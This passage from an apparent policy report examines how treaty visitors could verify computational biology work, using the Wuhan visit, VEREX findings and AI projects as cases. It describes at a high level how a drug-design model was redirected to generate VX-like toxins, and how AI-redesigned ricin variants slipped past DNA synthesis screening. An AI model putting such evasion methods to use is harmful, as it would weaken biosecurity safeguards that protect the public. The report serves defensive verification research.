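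One of the international experts, Peter Daszak, headed EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that the institute named as a research partner. Research partners know enough about a laboratory's work to ask good questions, but other governments are unlikely to see them as independent.

The visitors also had to agree their findings with their hosts, because the workplan required the entire team, Chinese and international, to review and endorse everything in the joint report. In Tbilisi, the visitors had written their report in private.

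### The spreadsheet and the patient list

Before the visit, people outside China had asked why a virus database was missing from the institute's website. The hosts told the team that it was an Excel spreadsheet, part of a national databank of samples, which had been online for ten years. They said they had planned to make it interactive but kept it offline after more than 3,000 cyberattacks.

Cyberattacks are a good reason to take a file off a public website, but a host could still open a copy on a laptop in a meeting room. WHO's account does not mention any visitor asking for this or any host offering it.

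Seeing the spreadsheet would not have been enough either, because anyone can delete rows without leaving a visible gap. The visitors would have needed something to compare it with, such as an older copy, a backup held elsewhere or the samples themselves. The institute said it stored all its samples, so an expert could at least have picked some freezer boxes at random and checked whether the file listed their contents.

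The team also lacked raw data about the first patients. Its workplan included a review of "raw interview data from early cases" and a line list, a table with one row for each possible case. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, told Reuters afterwards that the team had asked for the raw data on 174 early patients and received only a summary.

In that summary, Chinese officials wrote that 51 of the 174 cases had a link to the Huanan market, 113 had none, and six were unclear. These numbers add up to 170. The difference may be a typing error, or the officials may have counted four patients separately, but a reader cannot tell which without the list.

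Hospitals in Wuhan had also searched their records for patients who might have had COVID-19 before the outbreak became known. A panel of six Chinese experts reviewed the suspected cases and rejected all of them. WHO published the criteria, but the visitors needed the patient records to judge whether the panel had applied them well.

The joint report called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", partly because of the visit to the institute. *Coronavirus origins* (South China Morning Post) describes doubts about the team's access and suggests that unseen research notes could hold answers. *Risks from the laboratory?* (Jakob 2021) reports that the United States and 13 other countries criticised the lack of access to information, and that WHO's director-general called for further investigation of a possible laboratory accident. Chinese officials rejected such criticism as politically motivated.

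WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the available evidence, on balance, suggested the virus had spread naturally from animals to people. It also reported that China had not provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and biosafety at the city's laboratories. Without the laboratory information, the group could neither properly investigate whether a laboratory accident had occurred nor rule one out.

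The withheld files are not evidence for either explanation, because a government might refuse to share them to hide an accident, protect patients' privacy, avoid embarrassment over its early response or resist foreign pressure. In the years after the visit, people who already suspected the institute could treat the missing database as a sign of guilt, and people who trusted it could accept the explanation about hackers.

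### When the host holds the file

The clues at the Soviet institutes were mostly physical. The hosts had weeks to prepare and still left a dented chamber, oversized fermenters and a mill that nobody could move. A computational group has few such objects. Even a large server cluster looks the same whether it is used for vaccine design or weapons research. Staff can delete a suspicious program in seconds, or move it to a rented machine in another country.

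Clues from people's behaviour would carry over better to visits covering computational biology. A programmer can boast in a corridor as easily as a plague specialist can, and a simple question can still lead the hosts to make a phone call. But such behaviour mainly helps visitors decide where to look next, because it can have more than one explanation. The hosts at Vector, for example, might have stopped the tour to hide smallpox, or because nobody present had the authority to answer questions.

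Copies of files can both help and mislead visitors. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Alibek told staff at one Biopreparat institute to destroy its instructions for making weapons. Alibek and Handelman write that copies of every document remained at headquarters. A visitor to the institute would have found no weapons instructions in the safes and might have taken that as a sign of disarmament. Model weights are even easier to copy, so visitors who watch a group delete them learn only that one copy is gone.

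In early 2023, Chinese scientists briefly made genetic sequences from 2020 Huanan market samples available on GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. Researchers abroad downloaded copies before the data disappeared from view, so outsiders could still study it. WHO's advisers then urged China to release everything it had, according to The New Daily's *WHO calls on China to end secrecy about COVID’s origins* (2023).

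Visitors to a computational group would likewise learn more from records that other organisations hold, such as a cloud company's bills or a DNA supplier's orders. They could compare these with the group's own files and ask about anything missing. If every relevant file is on the group's own machines, visitors can check only whether the files agree with one another, and a careful host can make sure they do.

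## Computational projects of 2022 and 2025 as a visitor would see them

None of the six peer review exercises took foreign experts to a computational group, but three research teams have published enough about their projects to show what such experts would have found. A small drug company used its software to list toxic chemicals, researchers in California designed viruses on a computer and then built them, and a team led by Microsoft redesigned toxins to test the checks on DNA orders. All three teams had peaceful purposes, but visitors would have had to judge that from the rooms, the files and the staff.

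### A drug company's list of toxic molecules, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. It employs just over a dozen people on a university campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, according to WRAL TechWire. The organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and the chemical and biological weapons treaties, invited the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery software.

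Ekins and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, set their model, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them instead. In under six hours, a 2015 Mac produced a list of about 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances.

This was a chemical case, so it falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The company presented the work in 2021 and published it in 2022. It is still useful here because a peaceful group spent one night doing what a weapons designer might do, then described it.

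Visitors who arrived the next morning would have found an ordinary office with an old computer. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules, so the visitors would have had no chemicals to look for.

The list would not have stood out among the company's other files. Urbina told Scientific American that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used the model to look for Alzheimer's drugs that act on the same target as VX, so even a chemist who noticed the resemblance to VX could have accepted an innocent explanation. The best evidence on the computer was the instruction that set what the model rewarded. A visitor who could read the code and compare it with the usual version would have seen the change, but only if the staff had kept the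 altered version.

Only Ekins and Urbina knew the rest. They could have explained why they ran the model, and the conference organisers could have confirmed the invitation. The two men also said that they felt uneasy and stopped, without narrowing down the list or testing anything. Visitors would have found this harder to check, because a group that had continued and then deleted its later files would look the same. But they could have asked to see the company's recent orders from chemical suppliers.

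A visitor could also have overestimated the list. King's College London described the molecules as "highly toxic", but the model had only predicted this. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, not that the molecules would be toxic. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that the traditional agents would be easier for an attacker to use than a new design, because ways of making them are already known. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice.

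Since 2022, biological models have been used for more questions that once required animal experiments. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published in June 2026, reports that models can increasingly predict which hosts a virus will infect and what its mutations will do. If a weapons programme could replace some animal experiments with predictions, it would need fewer animal rooms and test chambers, which are among the things visitors have been best at noticing.

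### Viruses designed on a computer and built in a laboratory, 2025

In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, announced the first complete genomes designed by AI. The genomes were for bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

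The team used two models called Evo, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. They chose ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*, as a template. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers had nearly 300 of these made as DNA and put them into bacteria, and 16 produced working phages.

Visitors would have had far more to look at than in Raleigh. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes dedicated safety cabinets, special disposal procedures and equipment that never left the containment area. An expert could have seen that the laboratory suited work with phages and harmless bacteria. For a much stronger check, visitors could have picked a phage from the freezer, had an independent laboratory sequence its genome and compared the result with the published one.

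Visitors could have reviewed most of the computational work before travelling, because King and colleagues made their code, training data, adapted models and phage genomes public. The code is good evidence of purpose because it contains the rules for choosing designs. One rule kept only genomes with a spike protein similar to the template's, since this protein determines which bacteria the phage can infect. The researchers were therefore selecting for phages that would keep infecting a harmless host, whereas a team that wanted to harm people would have had to select for something else.

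Public files still leave gaps, because the team decided what to publish. The researchers tested 285 designs, according to the Arc Institute, but the paper lists only 18 entries in GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences. Only 16 designs worked, and the other two entries are probably the phages that emerged when the team grew its designs on resistant bacteria. The Arc Institute reported three resistant strains in 2025, but the 2026 paper has two. Researchers often revise experiments before publication, so the difference is no reason for suspicion, but a visitor could ask about it and expect to see the answer in a laboratory notebook.

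Visitors could have used the paper's list of who did what to choose whom to interview. Samuel King and Daniel Guo, for example, both generated and evaluated the genomes and worked on assembling them in the laboratory. Visitors could have asked each of them separately how the team chose its 285 designs, then compared the answers with records at Twist Bioscience, which the authors thank for help with DNA synthesis.

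Visitors might also have asked what else the models could design. The developers left viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, and the Arc Institute wrote that Evo therefore "cannot generate human viral sequences". King and colleagues make a similar claim only for the models before any further training. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the safeguard commendable but warned that further training could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easy this would be. Visitors to a group that uses Evo would therefore have to ask whether anyone had trained its copy further, and on what.

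The phage work is also some way from a weapon. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The template was one of the smallest and best-understood viruses, yet about 94% of the tested designs failed. A weapons programme would need a laboratory to find out which designs worked, and visitors could look for that laboratory.

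### Redesigned toxins and the checks on DNA orders, 2025

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleagues wondered whether AI could disguise a dangerous sequence from the screening software at DNA synthesis companies. They used protein-design tools to produce altered versions of ricin, a plant toxin, and sent the sequences to four of these companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the companies' checks, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

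The team then worked in confidence for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and others to improve the software. They published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) in *Science* that October, once many companies had adopted the improvements. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got past four widely used tools.

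This project would have looked the worst of the three to a visitor. A visitor to the team's offices in early 2024 would have seen only desks and screens, but the files contained thousands of redesigned toxins and a record of which ones escaped detection. Both would be useful to a weapons programme. The team was also keeping the work secret, which visitors would normally count against a host.

In this case, secrecy was the responsible choice. Security researchers likewise stay silent about a flaw in widely used software until the maker has fixed it. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, had advised the team against distributing an early version of the paper. The visitors could have confirmed the team's account with McKelvey and with the synthesis companies, whose staff knew about the project and were using its results. A secret weapons programme would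 have trouble producing such outside witnesses.

The results also affect how much visitors can learn from a DNA company's records. If a company reports that all of a group's orders passed screening, the visitors need to know which version of the screening software it used, since an older version might have missed a redesigned toxin. In some cases nobody will have screened the orders at all. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes most screening as voluntary and uneven, with no universal requirement to screen every order to the same standard.

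### Tiered access to the sensitive data

Other scientists normally need a study's data and code to check its results, but in this case the same material could have helped somebody get past the improved software. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release. Horvitz recalled "an obvious tension in the air" among the journal's reviewers.

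They settled on tiered access, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive material and handles requests in several steps:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they want to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
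3. The applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, with a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS releases the material. The team has sorted it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also lift restrictions when the risk falls, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. *Science* accepted the plan, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system.

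Tiered access is a form of managed access to computational results. It improves on the Munich rules because an outside organisation decides on each request, rather than the institute's own staff. That organisation also holds its own copy of the files, which the research team could not quietly change if a dispute arose later. Outsiders had no such copy of the Wuhan institute's virus database.

IBBIS has ties to Microsoft and the study, although Live Science calls it a neutral third party. Microsoft lists Tessa Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, among the people who carried out the study, and Microsoft pays for the access programme. Using a custodian with these ties is a sensible way to find people who understand the material. A government that distrusted Microsoft would still object, so a version for treaty visits would need a custodian that both the host and its critics accept.

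The rules would need other changes too. The committee looks for scientists with a relevant research project, which a diplomat or visiting expert judging compliance does not have. The non-disclosure promise could also prevent visitors from telling their governments what they found. The two sides could agree beforehand on what a visitor may report, such as whether the files match the host's declaration, without disclosing any sequences.

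Applicants also see only what the team chose to deposit. They can use it to check the published results, but they cannot tell whether the team designed something else and left it out.

### Is a design on a computer "development"?

All three projects had peaceful purposes, so none would break a rule like Article I, whatever the legal status of the files. The law is harder to apply when the purpose is hostile but nobody has made anything. If a defence ministry asked a computational group to design a virus for use as a weapon, and the group delivered a file before any laboratory had made the virus, lawyers could disagree about whether the state had already broken its promise never to "develop" biological agents.

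The Convention's text supports a good argument that development can begin with design, before anyone has made the agent. States promise not to "develop" agents as well as not to "produce" them, and the word "develop" would add very little if development could begin only after somebody had made the agent. Design is also a normal part of development, and few people would say that an aircraft company starts developing a plane when the first one leaves the factory.

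Several authors read Article I broadly, though not all their arguments extend to digital files. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, cite the words "whatever their origin or method of production" and the treaty's stated aim of completely excluding the use of biological agents as weapons. They also cite later review conferences, where states agreed that Article I covers new advances in biology and in any other science that bears on the treaty. Those sciences could include computer science. States also understand the article to cover the "components" of agents. Alexanian and colleagues use these points to show that the treaty covers synthetic DNA, which is a physical material. Extending the treaty to the digital sequence requires a further argument.

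Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, also favours a newer reading, arguing that the behaviour of states since 1972 has changed what Article I means for dangerous research. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that the treaty covers pathogens designed by AI because a technology's purpose matters, not its nature. But their reason is that such threats "still use biological agents", which a file on its own does not.

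The opposing argument starts from Article I, which Enemark describes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* as "silent on the question of research". The United States has long taken this silence to mean that it may study offensive uses of microbes as far as it needs to for defence, a position that goes back to a 1969 White House memorandum. American officials have not always agreed on the limits. In 1989, the head of the US Army's biodefence institute told the Senate that the treaty prohibits research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

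Enemark also discusses a purely computational case. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated smallpox attacks on cities to help plan vaccination, and one of them told the Washington Post, "We're trying to be the best terrorists we can be." Enemark considers the modelling lawful, which supports the view that computer work with an offensive subject can be permissible. It does not settle the ministry's case, because the Los Alamos team had a defensive purpose and was not designing an agent.

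Johnson and Kraska (2020), in *Some Synthetic Biology May Not be Covered by the Biological Weapons Convention*, read the treaty more narrowly and question whether it covers some weapons that do not fit the traditional meaning of "biological". Since lawyers can raise this doubt about a physical weapon, they could certainly raise it about a file. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) proposes expanding the definition to include "cyber-biothreats", which suggests that the paper considers the present wording inadequate. Bijl and colleagues, whose paper was published in the same month, think the definition needs no change.

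The Chemical Weapons Convention provides another argument for reading "develop" narrowly in the BWC. It prohibits "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", as well as developing them. The BWC has no such clause, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover early preparations. This argument is weaker than it looks, because states wrote the chemical treaty two decades later and its wording is little evidence of what "develop" meant in 1972. The chemical treaty also covers toxins, so a state that designed a new toxin for military use would have to answer for it under both treaties.

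The broad reading is more convincing when a state has commissioned the design for a weapon. The file is then part of a development project, even though it is not itself an agent. But no state has tested this reading in a formal complaint, and a government accused on the basis of files alone would certainly use the narrow one. The choice matters less often than the debate suggests:

| Situation | If Article I requires a physical agent | If Article I includes design |
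|---|---|---|
| A ministry commissions a virus for a weapon, and only the file exists | No breach yet | Breach |
| A company redesigns toxins to improve checks on DNA orders | No breach | No breach, because the purpose is protective |
| A government laboratory simulates a smallpox attack to plan vaccination | No breach | No breach, because the purpose is protective |
| A state gives a weapon design to another state's weapons programme | Probable breach of Article III | Probable breach of Article III |

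Article III forbids states to assist others "in any way" to make or acquire biological weapons. Giving them a design that helps them do so is assistance, whether or not the design itself counts as a biological agent.

The treaty also binds only states directly, not companies or universities. Article IV requires each state to prevent weapons work on its territory, so if a private group designed a weapon on its own initiative, visitors would have to ask whether national law prohibits this. Reviewers could answer that by reading the country's laws.

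For a group that works for its government, visitors would need evidence of who commissioned the design and what was planned next. Contracts, project proposals and messages to a wet lab could show this. Visitors who found only the sequence could report that the group had a dangerous design, but not that the state was developing a weapon.

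## What records and interviews can show about computational work

Contracts and messages can show why a group made a design, but visitors have to find them, understand them and judge whether they are genuine. In the early 1990s, the VEREX group of government experts considered what inspectors could learn from a laboratory's records and staff. They were thinking of fermenters and vaccine plants, but much of their advice also applies to computational work.

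### What the VEREX experts concluded

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts met four times in Geneva and published its conclusions in its *Report* (1993). The group judged 21 possible measures by six criteria, such as whether a measure could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work and whether it would expose commercial secrets. It also suggested rating measures by sensitivity and specificity, as doctors do with medical tests. A sensitive measure is likely to detect a violation, and a specific one is unlikely to raise a false alarm.

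The experts' definition of auditing covers "electronically held data" as well as paper. An auditor checks whether the records agree with one another and with the facility's declared purpose. The experts thought nobody could run a facility without records, except on a very small scale and with little supervision. Computational work can fall within that exception, as the overnight run in Raleigh did.

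The experts also warned that auditors might not notice if a host kept a false set of records. They preferred on-site audits because a host can more easily pass off a duplicate set when auditors read it elsewhere. Being on site helps less at a computational group, whose files may be on rented machines in another country. But the experts expected that auditors might have to follow a trail beyond the site, and doing so has become more important for computational work.

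The experts concluded that visual inspection has medium value by itself. Inspectors might notice undeclared equipment or too much production capacity, but most of the equipment also has peaceful uses, and a host can move some of it before inspectors arrive. The experts also found that identifying key equipment helps more with production and storage than with development. Designing an agent on a computer is part of development, the stage where looking around would help visitors least.

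None of the 21 measures was reliable alone, but the experts expected more from combinations, such as using interviews and audits to decide where to take samples. A computational group has little to sample, so visitors cannot rely on sampling, which could most directly show that a document is false. They have to check the group's records against others, preferably ones the group does not control.

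Combining measures also increases the risk that secrets leak. The Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a vaccine factory, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical plant. All three reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets. These trials were friendly, but they are still better evidence than the fears of a company that has never had such an inspection.

### What NTI proposed in 2025

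More than 30 years later, Stiefel and colleagues updated the list of options, drawing on interviews and on a workshop in Amsterdam with more than 30 experts. They do not endorse every idea they include.

Two of the proposed options concern computational work directly. During a visit, experts could use digital forensics to examine the traces that computer work leaves behind, including log files, dataset versions, simulation settings and records of requests to cloud AI services. The companies that run those services also have their own logs off-site, which may contain the DNA sequences and questions that a group submitted, with the time of each request.

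The two options are much more useful together, because visitors could compare the group's record of its requests with the company's. If the company's log has 900 requests for March and the group's has 700, the visitors can ask about the difference. Stiefel and colleagues do not report a trial of either method at a computational group, so nobody knows how long such a comparison would take or how often an innocent group would fail it.

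They also want governments to define a threat model, a description of the kinds of weapons work that a transparency system should detect. Visitors need one to decide which records to request. Visitors worried that a ministry has commissioned a weapon should start with contracts and reports to the sponsor. If the worry is that one employee is misusing the group's computers, they should start with job logs, because there may be no contract.

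States would struggle to agree on a threat model. Many governments have their own, but these are often classified. Some experts also fear that a detailed model would show a weapons programme what to do or avoid. Stiefel and colleagues therefore suggest describing what ordinary research looks like and investigating departures from it instead.

Searching for unusual activity would have worked badly on two of the projects from 2022 and 2025. It would probably have flagged Microsoft's secret but protective work on toxins and missed the Raleigh company's run, which looked much like that company's earlier work. Such a search could still help visitors choose what to ask, as long as they do not treat unusual projects as suspicious.

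The most practical proposal is a pilot project in which non-profit organisations would work with companies or universities to test how visitors can collect samples and data, and to find out which information is necessary and sufficient to understand a laboratory's work. Governments would try similar procedures in their peer reviews. A computational group would be a good site for the pilot, since the six peer review exercises provide almost no experience with digital records.

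### Nine kinds of records

A computational group creates many records in its normal work. The table lists who else may have a copy of each record and what it may mean if the group cannot provide it.

| Record | Who else may have a copy | What a missing record may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Project proposal | The funder and partner institutions | The group paid for the work itself, started it informally or has not named its sponsor |
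| Dual-use review | A safety committee or the funder | No rule required a review, or nobody thought of one |
| Dataset list | Archives and companies that supplied the data | Poor record-keeping, or data that the group does not want to discuss |
| Code history | A code-hosting company and collaborators | Somebody worked outside the shared system |
| Job log | A cloud company or university computing centre | Routine deletion, or work on another machine |
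| Model weights | The original developer, if the group downloaded them | Very little, because other copies may exist |
| Cloud bill | The cloud company and the finance office | The group owns its machines, or a partner paid |
| DNA order | The synthesis company and the wet lab | Nobody tested the designs, or another laboratory ordered the DNA |
| AI agent transcript | The AI company, if it keeps its logs | Nobody saved it, or the agent ran on the group's own machines |

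Nearly every gap in the records has a possible innocent explanation, but a missing record is stronger evidence if the group would normally have kept it. If a university deletes all job logs after 90 days, a missing log from last year means nothing. If the log is complete except for two weeks in May, visitors should ask what happened then and look for a second source, such as a cloud bill or a system administrator's note from those weeks. Without one, people tend to see the gap as confirming what they already believe, as they did with the missing database in Wuhan.

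### Proposals and dual-use reviews

A project proposal can show who wanted the work, who paid for it and what they planned to do with the results. Visitors should read it before they look at any code, so that they can check whether the later work resembles the plan. A vaccine project, for example, should produce designs that a vaccine developer could use and involve a partner who can test vaccines.

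Applicants write proposals to persuade somebody, and a government that secretly commissions a weapon could give a research group a respectable proposal to show visitors. The funder's copy of the proposal helps only if the funder is independent of that government. Progress reports and payments are harder to invent afterwards because they have to match the dates and amounts in other people's financial records.

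A dual-use review shows whether anybody considered how others might misuse the work, and what they decided. As in Munich, visitors need completed reviews, not just blank forms. Several organisations may have copies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, as writing that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research.

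That American policy, which the White House released in July 2026, applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it does not prohibit purely computational research, even on models that could help design new agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. A group that stops at the design stage may therefore have no review to show, and visitors should not count that against it. They could ask whether anyone reviews a design before it goes to a wet lab.

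### Datasets, code and model weights

A list of the datasets used to train a model shows what it could have learned. This is particularly useful when a group has trained a published model further. At a group that uses Evo, for instance, the list might quickly show whether anyone had added the human viruses that the developers left out of the original training data. To check the list, visitors could ask a data supplier what the group had downloaded, or ask the staff to repeat part of the training with the listed data and compare the results.

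Most programmers keep their code in a version control system, which records each change, its date and the name attached to it. Visitors can use this history to see how a project developed. They might find that somebody changed the score that a program tries to maximise, and that a colleague asked why. Such comments are good evidence because people usually write them to get work done, without expecting visitors to read them.

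The history of a code collection also has gaps. Researchers often try out ideas in files they never add to the shared system, and the collection's owner can edit the recorded history. Collaborators may still have older copies, which visitors can compare with the current one.

Visitors can use model weights to confirm which model a group has. They can calculate the file's hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the published version. The group has an unmodified copy if the two match; otherwise somebody has changed the file, and visitors can ask how. They can also run test questions to see what the model can do.

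Model weights do not record how a model has been used. Designing a thousand toxins with a model leaves its file unchanged unless somebody trains it on the results. Visitors who examine only the weights can learn what the group could do, but almost nothing about its past work.

### Job logs, with two illustrative calculations

Visitors can use a job log to confirm that a declared project took place and to see when it ran and under whose account, but the log often contains little about the content of the work. An entry may give a program's name and running time but not the sequences it produced, so visitors also need the code, settings and output for the jobs they want to understand.

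The numbers in the next two examples are invented, but they give an idea of what visitors could learn from totals and samples.

Suppose a group has 64 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they could provide 64 × 8,760 = 560,640 GPU-hours. An undeclared design project that used 100 GPU-hours would account for about 0.018% of that total, and an accounting error of 1% would be about 56 times as large. Visitors therefore could not find the project by comparing total use with the electricity bill or the group's budget.

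Total GPU-hours are a reasonable check for large undeclared training runs. Training a model on all 64 chips for 30 days, for example, would have used 46,080 GPU-hours, or about 8% of the year's capacity. Totals are not a reasonable check for a short run of an existing model, which may be enough to produce a dangerous design.

Suppose that the group ran 20,000 jobs in a year and that five of them belong to a project the visitors would want to know about. If the visitors draw 400 jobs at random, or 2% of the log, each of the five has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance of missing all five is about 0.98⁵, or 90%.

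Reviewers who draw a relevant job must also recognise it. For projects of different sizes, the table shows the chance of drawing at least one relevant job and the chance of recognising at least one, assuming reviewers recognise half of those they see.

| Relevant jobs among 20,000 | Chance of drawing at least one in 400 | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 10% | About 5% |
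| 50 | About 64% | About 40% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | About 99% |

The last column is probably too optimistic because it is calculated as if reviewers had an independent chance of spotting each dangerous job. A reviewer who does not understand why one design is dangerous will probably miss the others for the same reason.

The visitors would need a sample of about 9,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the five. Reviewing that sample at five minutes per job would take 750 hours, compared with about 33 hours for the original 400. The VEREX experts' warning about random samples was right for small projects. But a sustained programme would leave hundreds of jobs, so even a modest sample would almost certainly include some.

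Visitors can improve their chances by having a computer search all 20,000 entries for jobs that belong to no declared project, or for runs of a particular model. They should still draw some jobs at random, since the host cannot predict which ones they will pick. Both methods depend on a complete log, and neither helps if the work was done on a machine the log does not cover.

### Cloud bills and DNA orders

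Outsiders' records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In 1995, UN inspectors showed Iraqi officials documents about imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, which Iraq had bought in far larger amounts than civilian work required. According to Stiefel and colleagues, the documents put pressure on the officials, who eventually admitted that a weapons programme existed, although the documents did not prove it. Guests on a voluntary visit would have much less leverage than those inspectors, who had powers that the UN had imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War.

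A cloud bill can confirm how much computing a group rented and when, and it may reveal a second account or a partner that nobody mentioned. It does not usually show what the machines calculated, but visitors could use it to check whether the job logs are complete. If the group paid for 5,000 GPU-hours in June and its logs account for 3,000, the staff should be able to explain the rest, perhaps by showing that someone left rented machines running.

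DNA orders provide stronger evidence because they show which designs someone wanted to turn into physical material. Visitors can compare the sequences in an order with the project's design files and trace the delivery to a wet lab. If a group says its designs are purely theoretical, an order for one of them would contradict that claim.

How long a supplier keeps order records depends partly on the company. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes guidance under which all parties keep records when they transfer sequences of concern. The guidance helps less with a new design that nobody has recognised as dangerous. A group of synthetic biology researchers and companies pointed out in EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) that suppliers' record-keeping had no measurable standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's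 open letter to Congress, *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, notes that many of the largest suppliers already record orders voluntarily and asks lawmakers to make this compulsory.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal money for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. The US standards institute still has to write the detailed rules. Visitors would benefit if those rules set a minimum time for keeping order records, but a group without American funding could still buy from a supplier the rules do not cover.

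Visitors on a voluntary exercise cannot demand records from a private company, but the host, as a customer, can ask the company to send them directly to the visitors. Records that pass through the host first are much weaker evidence. Stiefel and colleagues expect DNA companies to be reluctant because such data are normally private, so the host should obtain the companies' agreement well before the visit.

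### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running a biological design tool and using the results to decide what to try next. Its transcript can contain the user's instructions, the tools it used and their outputs. This may be the most informative record for a visitor, because it can link the user's stated aim to the resulting design.

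Visitors need to see the AI agent's transcript and the design tool's log together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that agents and biological tools may have combined capabilities that testers would miss by examining either one alone. Similarly, the design tool's log may contain a few ordinary-looking runs, while the instructions that explain them are in the agent's transcript.

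Some evidence already shows what AI companies can learn from their users' activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including biological ones, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that in May a scientist asked the company's Claude model for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes another case, which involved "a generative pipeline that optimized toxin characteristics", the kind of computational design work that visitors would want to examine.

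Anthropic described five biological cases. In each, it suspected that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country where it does not allow access, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. The company also accused them of disguising the purpose of their research but did not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

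Even a company with access to its users' activity could identify worrying work without establishing what the work was for. Scientists in a blocked country have to hide their location to use the model at all, which may explain some of the secrecy. Visitors would start with less data than Anthropic had, but they could interview the scientists, ask for their contracts and visit the laboratory that was to receive the results, which Anthropic apparently could not do.

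### Can visitors trust the records?

Most of these records are ordinary files, and the people who keep them can change them. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose a system that would make such changes visible. Each time a researcher used a design tool, the system would add an entry to a log, and a chip in the computer would sign it. Each entry would also contain a hash of the previous entry. If someone altered an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

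The methods are mature in other fields, and Berke and colleagues consider the non-technical obstacles more serious than the technical ones. No organisation exists to run a shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have staff who could review the logs and act on them. They recommend that policymakers resolve these problems before spending more on the technology.

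Governments could use similar tools for their own reports. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) suggests that a distributed ledger, a record copied across many computers, could show when officials created, changed or sent a document. Nobody has yet used one for BWC reporting.

Such a system would have settled some of the doubts about the Wuhan spreadsheet, because outsiders could have checked whether anyone had removed rows. An unaltered log could still omit a project that a researcher ran on another computer. Visitors would have good reason to trust the entries they read, but would still need bills, orders and interviews to find out whether the log was complete.

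### Interviewing the people who did the work

The VEREX experts thought inspectors could learn a lot from staff, including who manages a site, who pays for it, whether its scientists are allowed to publish and how it is connected to the military. They rated interviews as poor at resolving doubts about compliance, though useful for an overall judgement. Employees may refuse to cooperate, give rehearsed answers or lie. Most may also know nothing about a prohibited project, because managers would tell only a few people.

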